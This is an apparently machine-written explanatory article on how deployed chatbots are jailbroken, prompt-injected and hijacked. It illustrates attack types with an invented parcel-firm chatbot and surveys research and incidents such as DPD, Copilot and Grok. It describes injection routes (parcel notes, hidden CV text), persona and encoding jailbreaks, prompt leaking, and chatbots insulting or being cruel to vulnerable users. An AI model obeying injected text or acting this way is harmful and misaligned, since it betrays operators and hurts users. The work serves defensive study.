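# Harms from manipulated language models: offensive output, off-purpose answers and exposed design flaws

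## What it means to manipulate a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Businesses deploy these models for tasks such as answering customers, searching documents and drafting letters. Manipulating a deployed model means giving it input designed to make it behave in a way that its developer, or the business using it, did not intend.

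The input used to manipulate a deployed language model is usually only words. Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* that such an attacker leaves the model itself intact, and needs neither knowledge of its inner design nor access to the machines it runs on. The attacker needs only the ability to send the system messages, or control over a page or document that the system will later process. Other attacks plant material in the training data or alter the model's internal numbers directly, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists as separate capabilities.

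### The parts of a deployed system

The provider, the company that trains the model, starts with pre-training. It runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model until it predicts well which token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next. In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses a consequence of this training. The model only ever predicts the next token, and nothing inside it marks some text as instructions and other text as data.

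Pre-training gives the model both wanted and unwanted abilities and tendencies, so the provider trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human judgements of which of two answers is better. This second stage produces the polite assistant that people know, and it includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Vassilev and colleagues describe these steps as curbing harmful output and note that attackers try to re-enable what the training suppressed.

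The operator is the business that puts the model into its own product. Suppose a parcel firm wants a chatbot on its website. It rents access to a provider's model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that customers normally do not see. The prompt limits the chatbot to tracking, prices and redelivery, and requires it to be polite. It also sets the most compensation the chatbot may offer without asking a human, a figure the firm wants kept from customers. The firm connects a tool that looks up a parcel by number and returns its record, including a free-text note from the sender. It also adds a classifier, a separate automatic filter that checks answers for abusive language. The deployed system consists of the model, system prompt, tool, filter and chat window.

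The users are the firm's customers. Third parties are everyone else the system involves, such as the sender who wrote the note, or a driver who has never opened the chat but is the subject of a customer's complaint.

A flaw in the provider's model can appear in every product that other organisations build on it. Each product also adds its own openings for manipulation, such as the parcel records in this example.

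When a customer types a question, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation and any parcel record into one long text, the context, and the model continues it. The pieces do not have equal standing. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a study that tries to put the field's vocabulary in order, summarise from vendors' documents how much authority each source of instructions should have:

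| Source of instructions | Who controls it in the parcel example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules and safety training | The provider | Absolute |
| Provider's own system prompt | The provider | Full |
| Operator's system prompt and tool definitions | The parcel firm | High |
| User's message | The customer | Medium |
| Retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, uploaded files | Anyone, including the sender of a parcel | None |

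By default, text from a lower row must not override an instruction from a higher one, however commanding it sounds. Damianakis and Psounis add that the ranking is not a formal standard and that vendors disagree about some entries, such as the model's own earlier replies. Providers train models to respect the ranking, but according to David C, current models do not enforce any security boundary inside the prompt.

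### Jailbreaks, injections, hijacking and leaking

A jailbreak is a manipulation that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is a manipulation in which input text takes effect as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text is in a page, email or document that the system processes on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no direct contact with the recruiter's software but hides a sentence in a CV telling the software to approve it.

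The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and two years later *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still described the two terms as often conflated. That paper distinguishes them by the attacker's aim and adds that the jailbreaker is typically the user. Damianakis and Psounis offer a different distinction, which is probably more useful. They define a jailbreak by its goal and its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user. One input can therefore be both, or only one. Making a support chatbot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the operator's rules but no safety rule. A jailbreak sent to a bare model with no system prompt is not an injection, because there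 is no operator's instruction to override. NIST, the security organisation MITRE and the software-security foundation OWASP each divide the field differently, and agree on little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis also give prompt injection a formal statement. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the outside data. The attacker inserts a text x into u (direct) or into some part of d (indirect). The system produces a response R, and a judge, meaning a fixed yes-or-no test, decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O against the rules in force. The attacker searches for the x that makes

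Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

as large as possible. This is a probability because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same text can fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. A careless judge will spoil the figure.

Two further terms, both from *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), describe what the attacker gets the system to do. Goal hijacking there meant making the model print a sentence of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking meant making it print its own instructions. Perez and Ribeiro tested both on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's public examples and simple handwritten attacks. Hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts when the sentence was short and hateful,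 and in 70% when it was harmless. Leaking succeeded in up to 23.6% of attempts, but another wording of the same demand succeeded in only 2.9%.

A summary of the paper by the firm AE Studio concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the results only partly support this. Of the five GPT-3 versions tested, the newest was by far the most vulnerable, at 58.6%, and the smallest was the least, at 13.8%. The other three were within seven points of one another and did not rank in order of size. All five models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The paper's terms are still used, though more loosely. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) already defined hijacking as redirecting the model from its original objective to any new goal the attacker wants, whereas *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning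 for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which extended the 2022 tests to other models, counted only making the model print a set phrase. The broader definition fits what people actually do to chatbots.

The parcel firm's chatbot can be manipulated in all of these ways. A customer with a lost parcel coaxes it into writing a rude verse about the firm and its driver. This is goal hijacking, and whether it is also a jailbreak depends on whose rule the verse breaks. The provider may allow comic rudeness that the firm forbids, but racial abuse would break the provider's rules as well. A student gets the chatbot to write a history essay. The essay is unobjectionable, but it is off-purpose output, and the firm pays for the computing. In a case of prompt leaking, another customer extracts the chatbot's hidden instructions, including the compensation limit. Finally, a sender fills the note on a parcel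 with an instruction to recommend a rival courier, and the recipient, who asks where the parcel is, receives an advertisement. This is an indirect injection, and here the user is the person deceived.

### Malfunction, misconfiguration and plain requests

A chatbot can produce the same bad answers with nobody attacking it. If a customer asks about a late delivery, the parcel firm's chatbot might falsely state that the firm refunds every late parcel in full. This is a malfunction, since no one prompted the chatbot to invent the policy. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures, including plain inaccuracy, from their subject because they arise without adversarial use. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), which summarises a framework by Tianyu Cui and colleagues, makes a similar distinction by location,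 assigning invented facts to the model and adversarial prompts to the input.

Other cases are misconfiguration, where the operator is at fault. If the firm pastes last year's price list into the system prompt, the chatbot is working correctly when it quotes those prices. If the firm forgets to say which subjects are off limits, the chatbot breaks no instruction by writing a history essay.

Other users simply ask and get an answer, as when a customer wants a birthday message to go with a parcel and the chatbot writes one. A plain request can also be for something harmful. The MIT AI Risk Repository distinguishes between prompts on unsafe topics from benign users and prompts engineered with clear intent to attack, although the two look alike in a log. If a system gives dangerous material to anyone who asks, its safeguards have failed, but it would be odd to say that someone tricked it.

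Manipulation differs from all of these because someone has designed the input to get behaviour that the provider or operator did not intend. In practice, the categories can be hard to tell apart because the evidence is often a screenshot.

Secrets in the context often cause trouble. Vassilev and colleagues report that models will sometimes repeat private information from a conversation when simply asked, and can reveal the contents of documents in the same way. If a customer idly asks the parcel chatbot what its instructions are, it might recite them, including the compensation limit. In that case the customer made a plain request, the firm had put a secret where the model could repeat it, and the model failed to follow an instruction. An attacker could have typed the same question, so the wording alone does not show whether it was an idle question or an attack.

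Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison used the phrase "accidental prompt injection" for an incident involving someone's demonstration that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's own software. Any innocent document can contain instructions, and a model cannot reliably tell that they are not addressed to it. In long conversations, a model can also move away from its trained assistant character (persona drift) without the user planning it.

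Because a model's output varies by chance, one transcript shows that an output is possible, but not what caused it. To find the cause, an investigator would have to run the conversation many times, with and without the suspicious passage, and compare how often the bad answer appears. Public reports of chatbot failures seldom include such tests, so it is reasonable to treat the label "manipulated" as tentative when the only evidence is a screenshot.

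### From input to harm

A successful manipulation causes harm in steps: an input changes the system's behaviour, the system produces a different output, the output affects people, and the attacker gains information. The process can fail at any step, and it usually fails early. Damianakis and Psounis collected entries to two public prompt-injection contests, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

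Manipulation can change a model's behaviour in ways the user doesn't see. The parcel chatbot may write an abusive verse that the classifier blocks, so the customer sees only a stock apology. If a system can act through tools, the changed behaviour may be a command sent to another program, with nothing unusual on the screen.

Who is harmed depends on where the output goes. If the angry customer laughs at the verse and closes the window, there is little harm, but posting it embarrasses the firm and may expose the name of the driver, who had no part in the exchange. Derner and colleagues list financial loss, data breaches, privacy violations, emotional harm and damage to reputation among the consequences. They sort attacks by whether the target is the user, the model, or a third party against whom the attacker uses the model. The target is not always the party harmed. For example, an attack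 that leaks the compensation limit targets the model but harms the firm.

Attackers can use the model's output to improve their next attempt. They learn from a refusal which wording did not work, and from a partial answer what to press on. A leaked system prompt is more useful because it contains the operator's rules, so the attacker can tailor the next attempt to that application. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and therefore advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. At the parcel firm there might be no failed call to notice, because the customer who read the hidden instructions opens a new chat, reports a damaged vase and asks for exactly the permitted sum in compensation.

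## Why a model can be moved out of its intended behaviour

When the note on a parcel makes the firm's chatbot recommend a rival courier, the model has followed data as if it were an order. This happens because of how the software assembles the input. When the chatbot writes an abusive verse at a customer's request, it has followed an instruction that it should have refused, even though customers may give it instructions. This failure has more to do with how the provider trained the model. According to research from 2026, the polite assistant is only one of many characters a model can play, and training holds the model to that character loosely.

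### Instructions and data in one channel

Older technologies had the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the American telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could work as a command. The weakness remained until AT&T redesigned its switches. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked.

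Databases had a similar problem. Suppose the parcel firm's website looks customers up by surname, and the program inserts the visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname may get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. Programmers can stop it with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the surname and supplies the surname separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret anything the visitor types as an instruction.

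A language model has no such gap to fill, because its instructions and the parcel record reach it as one text. The software puts markers between the pieces, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat the text after them differently. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes David C's opinion that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He is talking about a guaranteed fix. Training may get a model to ignore nearly all the instructions in parcel notes, but a parameterised query stops every injected SQL command.

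### Conflicting aims and gaps in safety training

The shared channel doesn't explain why a model obeys a forbidden request from a user entitled to give it instructions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that later work still uses.

Wei and colleagues called one cause competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes refusing conflict with the other two aims. Some of their attacks added harmless-looking demands about the form of the answer. The model tends to meet such demands because its training penalised refusals of harmless instructions. Once an answer has begun in a compliant tone, a refusal is also improbable, because text rarely changes direction like that partway through. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced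 the original demand with a neutral one, and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. It also gave no forbidden answer to any prompt in the test set when they reversed a set of demands. The effect therefore depended on what the demands asked for, not just on the extra text.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses far more text than safety training, and more varied text, so the model acquires abilities that the safety examples don't cover. The parcel chatbot might decline to write an abusive verse in English but write it in a language that those examples barely covered. Wei and colleagues showed the effect with requests written in a text encoding meant for computers. The large models of the time could read these requests and answered them without the usual refusals. Wei and colleagues inferred that the safety training had included no text this unnatural, which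 is plausible, though they did not have access to the providers' training data.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests adapted from the providers' own safety tests. For the strongest attacks, they added 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the providers' tests, which earlier safety work had targeted. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse and are weaker evidence of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

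Those models and percentages are obsolete. Wei and colleagues argued from them that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict of aims lies in what training optimises and a larger model gains further abilities that safety training then has to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination because safety training did not cover the combination. It presents its experiments as confirmation.

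### The assistant as one character among many

A pre-trained model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where this character lies among the others in the model's internal representations, and how reliably the model stays in it.

They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The number before the "B" in each name is the parameter count in billions. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

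With another model's help, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Five system prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions were of a kind that different characters would answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work. An automatic judge removed the answers in which the model had not really taken on the role, and the average activation over the remaining ones became that role's position. The researchers also put the same questions to each model in its ordinary state. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

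axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation of the roles)

The second average includes only answers in which the model took on the role completely, without mentioning that it was an AI. An activation's projection on the axis, or how far along the axis it lies, measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

Subtracting two averages always produces a direction, whether or not that direction is important in the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the line along which the roles differ most, leaving the default assistant out of the calculation. In all three models, this line had reviewers, evaluators, analysts and similar roles at one end and bards, ghosts or tricksters at the other. The default assistant fell very close to the professional end. The line pointed in a similar direction to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle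 layer, where 1 means identical directions.

The character also seems to predate assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two purely pre-trained models along the axis, the models more often completed sentences about their purpose as therapists or consultants would, and less often in religious terms. Assistant training apparently builds on helpful human characters that the model has already learned from its pre-training text.

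To test whether a model's position on the axis affects its behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of the axis to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. In one test, they gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked who they were. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model from Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering also made Llama and Gemma more likely to drop their identity as an AI, and at extreme strengths both wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

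The other test used jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would willingly comply. Across 1,100 combinations of character and harmful question, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the character, they gave harmful answers to the same kinds of question 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering the models towards the assistant lowered the harmful share significantly, mostly because they engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. Steering them away raised it slightly. An operator's instructions can also push a model towards another character, as xAI's instructions to its chatbot Grok did in July 2025.

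### What moves a model away from the assistant

Most users never tell a chatbot to be someone else, so Lu and colleagues also studied ordinary conversations. They had three other models play users with short biographies, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed mostly within the assistant's range when helping with coding and writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular literary voice. All three moved far away from that range in conversations about emotional troubles and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.

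Individual messages mattered more than the word "drift" suggests. The researchers could use the content of a user's message alone to predict much of the variation in where the next answer would land on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but hardly any of the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model in character. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and complaints that it was only performing its training moved it out. A long conversation can still move a model out of character gradually, because each message grows out of the previous exchange.

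Individual messages can also move a model back toward its intended behaviour. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and after enough of these, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

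The finding that coding keeps a model in its intended behaviour may not hold in long sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, which are systems that write and run programs over many steps. They copied sessions at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they used meaningless filler of the same length. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a four-step scale (0 to 3) of assistant-like manner. The change often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. A brief reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control experiments suggest that other interruptions might have much the same effect.

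The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations and stopped at 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues scored the wording of answers after hours of work. Naming Python as a favourite language does no harm, so the coding study is evidence of a change in manner and doesn't show that such models become easier to misuse.

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely. They opened 2,750 conversations, each with one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, and recorded where the first answer lay on the axis. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate run. The further the first answer lay from the assistant, the more of the later answers were harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings (the square of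 the correlation), and most of the variation has other sources, an obvious one being the choice of role. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. Close to the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

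### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant's range opens the way to harm, a provider could try to keep the model inside it. Constant steering would do so, but Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, the company's own account of the research, warns that it may damage the model's abilities. The researchers developed activation capping instead, which intervenes only when an activation falls below a set value on the axis:

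h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h is unchanged.

Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the default assistant's mean activation is (7, 4) and the mean over the roles is (3, 1). Their difference, (4, 3), has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). The assistant's mean projects onto v at 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, and the roles' mean at 3. Let the normal range begin at τ = 7.

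In the middle of a conversation the model produces the activation h = (2, 4). Its projection is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4, which is 3 below the range. The formula adds three times v and gives

(2, 4) + 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.4, 5.8).

The new projection is 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.6 × 5.8 = 7, exactly the permitted minimum. The activation's component at right angles to the axis, along (−0.6, 0.8), is still 2. Ideally, the correction preserves whatever the model was representing in that direction, such as the subject of the conversation.

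In the real models, Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-playing and ordinary answers, close to the default assistant's average. With the best settings, harmful answers to the character-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and the models' overall performance did not drop on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly. They reported these results for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma.

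They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user came to believe he or she was uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen had originally encouraged the belief, but with capping it answered the same messages more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

A 60% reduction would still leave many harmful answers, since success rates of 65% to 88% would fall only to roughly 26% to 35%. The gain could be smaller against new attacks, because the researchers chose their settings by comparing many candidates on these same tests. Their jailbreaks also came from a 2023 collection whose writers could not have known about the cap.

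The three models were mid-sized, were not among the most capable of their time, and did not use step-by-step reasoning (Qwen can, but the researchers switched it off). Other models played the users. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single straight line is a crude description of a character. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026), which examines individual features, uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction. Features that switched its model between answering as the assistant and telling a story also moved it between the assistant and role-play, which suggests that playing a character and narrating fiction share some mechanisms.

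Capping also requires changing numbers inside the model while it runs. Only the model's provider, or an operator that runs an open model on its own machines, can do that. The parcel firm rents access to a provider's model, so it can put filters around the model or insert a reminder into a long chat, but it cannot cap activations.

### Harmful answers and refusals inside the model

A different line of research asks which parts of a model produce the harmful text itself. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each parameter W contributed to them:

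I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I(W), so a parameter with a strongly negative I(W) supports the harmful answer. The researchers also calculated each parameter's importance for harmless tasks, then set to zero only the parameters that mattered for harmful answers but had little importance for harmless tasks.

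Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the models' parameters, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced their harmful output under several kinds of jailbreak. Parameters that the researchers had identified from requests for malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer rely on some of the same parameters. The altered models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. They also refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money.

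The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, so producing harmful text and understanding harm are at least partly separate abilities. Refusal is also separable from harmful production, because the researchers could impair either without impairing the other. This fits the older observation that a model can keep a forbidden ability that it normally refuses to use, and that a jailbreak can bring it out. The separation was clearer in models with safety training than in purely pre-trained ones, which suggests that such training reorganises the model internally even where its refusals remain easy to bypass.

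A model may refuse a question because it doesn't know the answer or because a rule forbids answering. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations behind these two kinds of refusal in six models. It used 213 sets of matched questions, each with one question the model can't answer, one it is forbidden to answer, and two similar ones it should answer. Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, and the differences emerged mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. If so, training a chatbot to admit ignorance more readily could also affect how it handles forbidden requests, and vice versa.

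The work on characters and the work on parameters seem to describe different stages of the same failure. A role or an emotional conversation moves the model away from the assistant, which makes it more likely to comply with a harmful request, and a small set of parameters then helps to produce the answer. That would explain why the demon and the angel differ at the same distance. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different models and neither tested the other's intervention. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which other researchers have linked to persona-like features. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the parameters for harmful answers did not prevent this effect, which is one sign that the stages are separate.

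The method is presented as a way to study models, not as a finished defence. Training the altered models on a few harmful examples restored most of the lost ability.

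## Offensive and abusive output

A model that drops its assistant persona may swear at a customer, praise Hitler or turn a stranger's photograph into a sexual image. The harm depends on the content, and at least as much on who sees it, whom it is about and how many copies the system makes.

### Who gets hurt

The parcel chatbot's rude verse could hurt the customer who reads it, the driver it mocks and, once it is online, the parcel firm. If the verse contained a slur against an ethnic group, some of its online readers would belong to that group.

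Some chatbots have their own social media accounts and reply in public, so an abusive answer is published without any user deciding to share it. A person mocked in a public post can't remove the copies other people make. Automation also lets one system produce far more abuse than a person could. Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 190 sexualised images a minute for eleven days, according to an estimate in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

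The harm from abusive output also depends on who reads it. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't care whether the user lives may amuse a tester but could endanger someone who is thinking of suicide, and only what they have typed can distinguish the two users to the chatbot. Children are also at greater risk. Cuthbertson (2026), in *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*, describes the removal of Talkie, an app that about 11 million people use each month to chat with invented companions. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found that its characters sent children sexually explicit and abusive messages. The app had an 18+ rating, but users stated their own age. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures move models away from the assistant character, and developers design companion apps to encourage long emotional conversations.

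### Tay and the repetition of users' words

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, years before today's large language models. The company designed it to imitate a good-natured young American woman. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating what users wrote within hours, then generated racially and politically charged conversations of its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

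Microsoft suspended Tay's account a day after the launch, as the Daily Dot recalled in 2024. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, counting harmless tweets as well as abusive ones, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and wrote that they did not represent what the company stood for or how it had designed Tay.

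Getting a chatbot to repeat a user's words is a simple way to produce abuse, since the attacker doesn't have to make the model break character. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeated abuse, a person had written the words, and Tay added Microsoft's name and an audience the writer might never have reached alone. The abuse that Tay generated itself is harder to attribute, because users presumably supplied the material and the direction but nobody had typed those sentences.

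### DPD's swearing chatbot

A case at the parcel delivery company DPD in January 2024 closely resembles that of the invented parcel firm. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to find a missing parcel through DPD's support chat. The chatbot could not help him or connect him with a person, so he began to play with it. At his request, it told a joke and then wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD that could not track parcels, and whose closure made everyone rejoice. It also described DPD as the worst delivery firm in the world, and swore when he asked it to, after telling him that it was not allowed to.

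Beauchamp posted the exchange on X. The post had 800,000 views within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. Digital Trends' *AI chatbot goes rogue during customer service exchange* (2024) later put the total at nearly two million. DPD disabled the AI part of the chat at once. The company said it had used AI in the chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. The chatbot appeared to be back online by the following Monday.

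The update DPD cited may have weakened some restriction, but Beauchamp's screenshots show that the chatbot swore because he asked it to. The chatbot remarked that it wasn't allowed to swear. If that was accurate, its instructions still included the rule and his request overrode it, but the remark is weak evidence because a model can also invent a rule. The poem was embarrassing partly because it was accurate, as the chatbot had failed to help. An ordinary complaint about DPD's customer service would have made the same point to far fewer people.

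Știrile ProTV's *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client „idiotule"* reports that a Romanian bank's chatbot insulted a customer without being asked to. The customer, who banks with Libra Internet Bank, had asked its AI assistant, Lia, about the terms of some services. After several messages he wrote that he was wasting his time. Lia replied that it wanted him to talk to a human, called him an idiot and promised to transfer him to a colleague. The bank apologised, added more prohibitions to the system and said that such agents can, in rare situations, copy language that people have exposed them to. In the reported exchange, though, the only provocation was his remark about wasted time.

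### Copilot and the user who mentioned PTSD

In February 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot chatbot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that emojis would cause them extreme pain, and asked it not to use any. Davalos and Bass (2024) report in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Copilot used one anyway, apologised, and then did it three more times. It then wrote that it had no emotions and did not care whether the user lived or died, or had PTSD.

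The user posted the exchange on Reddit, and hundreds of comments under one post about the prompt contained variations. Reporter Jacob Roach assumed the screenshots were fake until he tried the request himself. His Digital Trends article, *'Take this as a threat' — Copilot is getting unhinged again*, describes 20 or more attempts. Copilot ended some of the conversations without incident, but whenever it added an emoji at the end of the first paragraph, the text turned nasty. In one answer, it described itself as the user's tormentor. It stayed apologetic when Roach mentioned only great distress, and it handled requests about punctuation well. It pointed to help for people with PTSD in only one chat.

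Roach could not see inside the model, but his results suggest a mechanism. He used Copilot's informal "Creative" mode, which produces many emojis, so the model would sometimes add one anyway. The context then contained a speaker who had promised not to hurt a vulnerable person and had immediately done so. Because the model produces plausible continuations of text, it may have continued as a cruel speaker would. Wei and colleagues observed that text seldom changes direction partway through, which would explain why the answer got worse instead of recovering. Nobody has tested this account on Copilot, and it doesn't explain why illness made the replies darker than distress did.

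Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, got another disturbing answer around the same time when he asked Copilot whether he should end it all. Copilot was encouraging at first, but then wrote that perhaps he had nothing to live for, and ended with a devil emoji. In a passage that Quartz quotes, it also told him that he could not tell whether it cared about him.

Microsoft investigated and strengthened its filters. According to Davalos and Bass, the company said the cause was a small number of prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that users would not encounter the problem when they used Copilot as intended. Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. Roach admitted that he and many Reddit users were trying to break the chatbot. The original user did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether the PTSD was real.

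Microsoft's explanation fits Roach's attempts better than it fits the request for a conversation without emojis. Someone with such a condition might well make that request, and nothing in its wording would let a filter identify it as an attack. The same is true of Fraser's question, which is close to what a suicidal person might type. Even if both users were testing the system, they showed how it could answer someone asking sincerely.

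### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Copilot gave its worst answers to one user at a time, whereas Grok replies in public threads from its own account on X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, later published an unusually specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length.

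According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when the company updated software upstream of the Grok account. The update added old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies. xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

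The company then looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reposted the passage that names three of them. They were instructions for Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people; to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply; and to write engaging replies that sounded human and did not repeat the post.

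xAI said that the lines together led Grok, in some circumstances, to set aside its core values to please the user. They also made it reinforce leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The instruction about tone made Grok put matching the previous posts, however unsavoury, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

Earlier posts in a thread are outside data and should have no authority over the model. The old lines left that rule formally in place but told the model to write in the manner of the thread, so a model that followed them would answer a hateful thread with more hatred. An attacker didn't need to write an instruction, because hostile posts were enough, even those by people who weren't trying to influence Grok.

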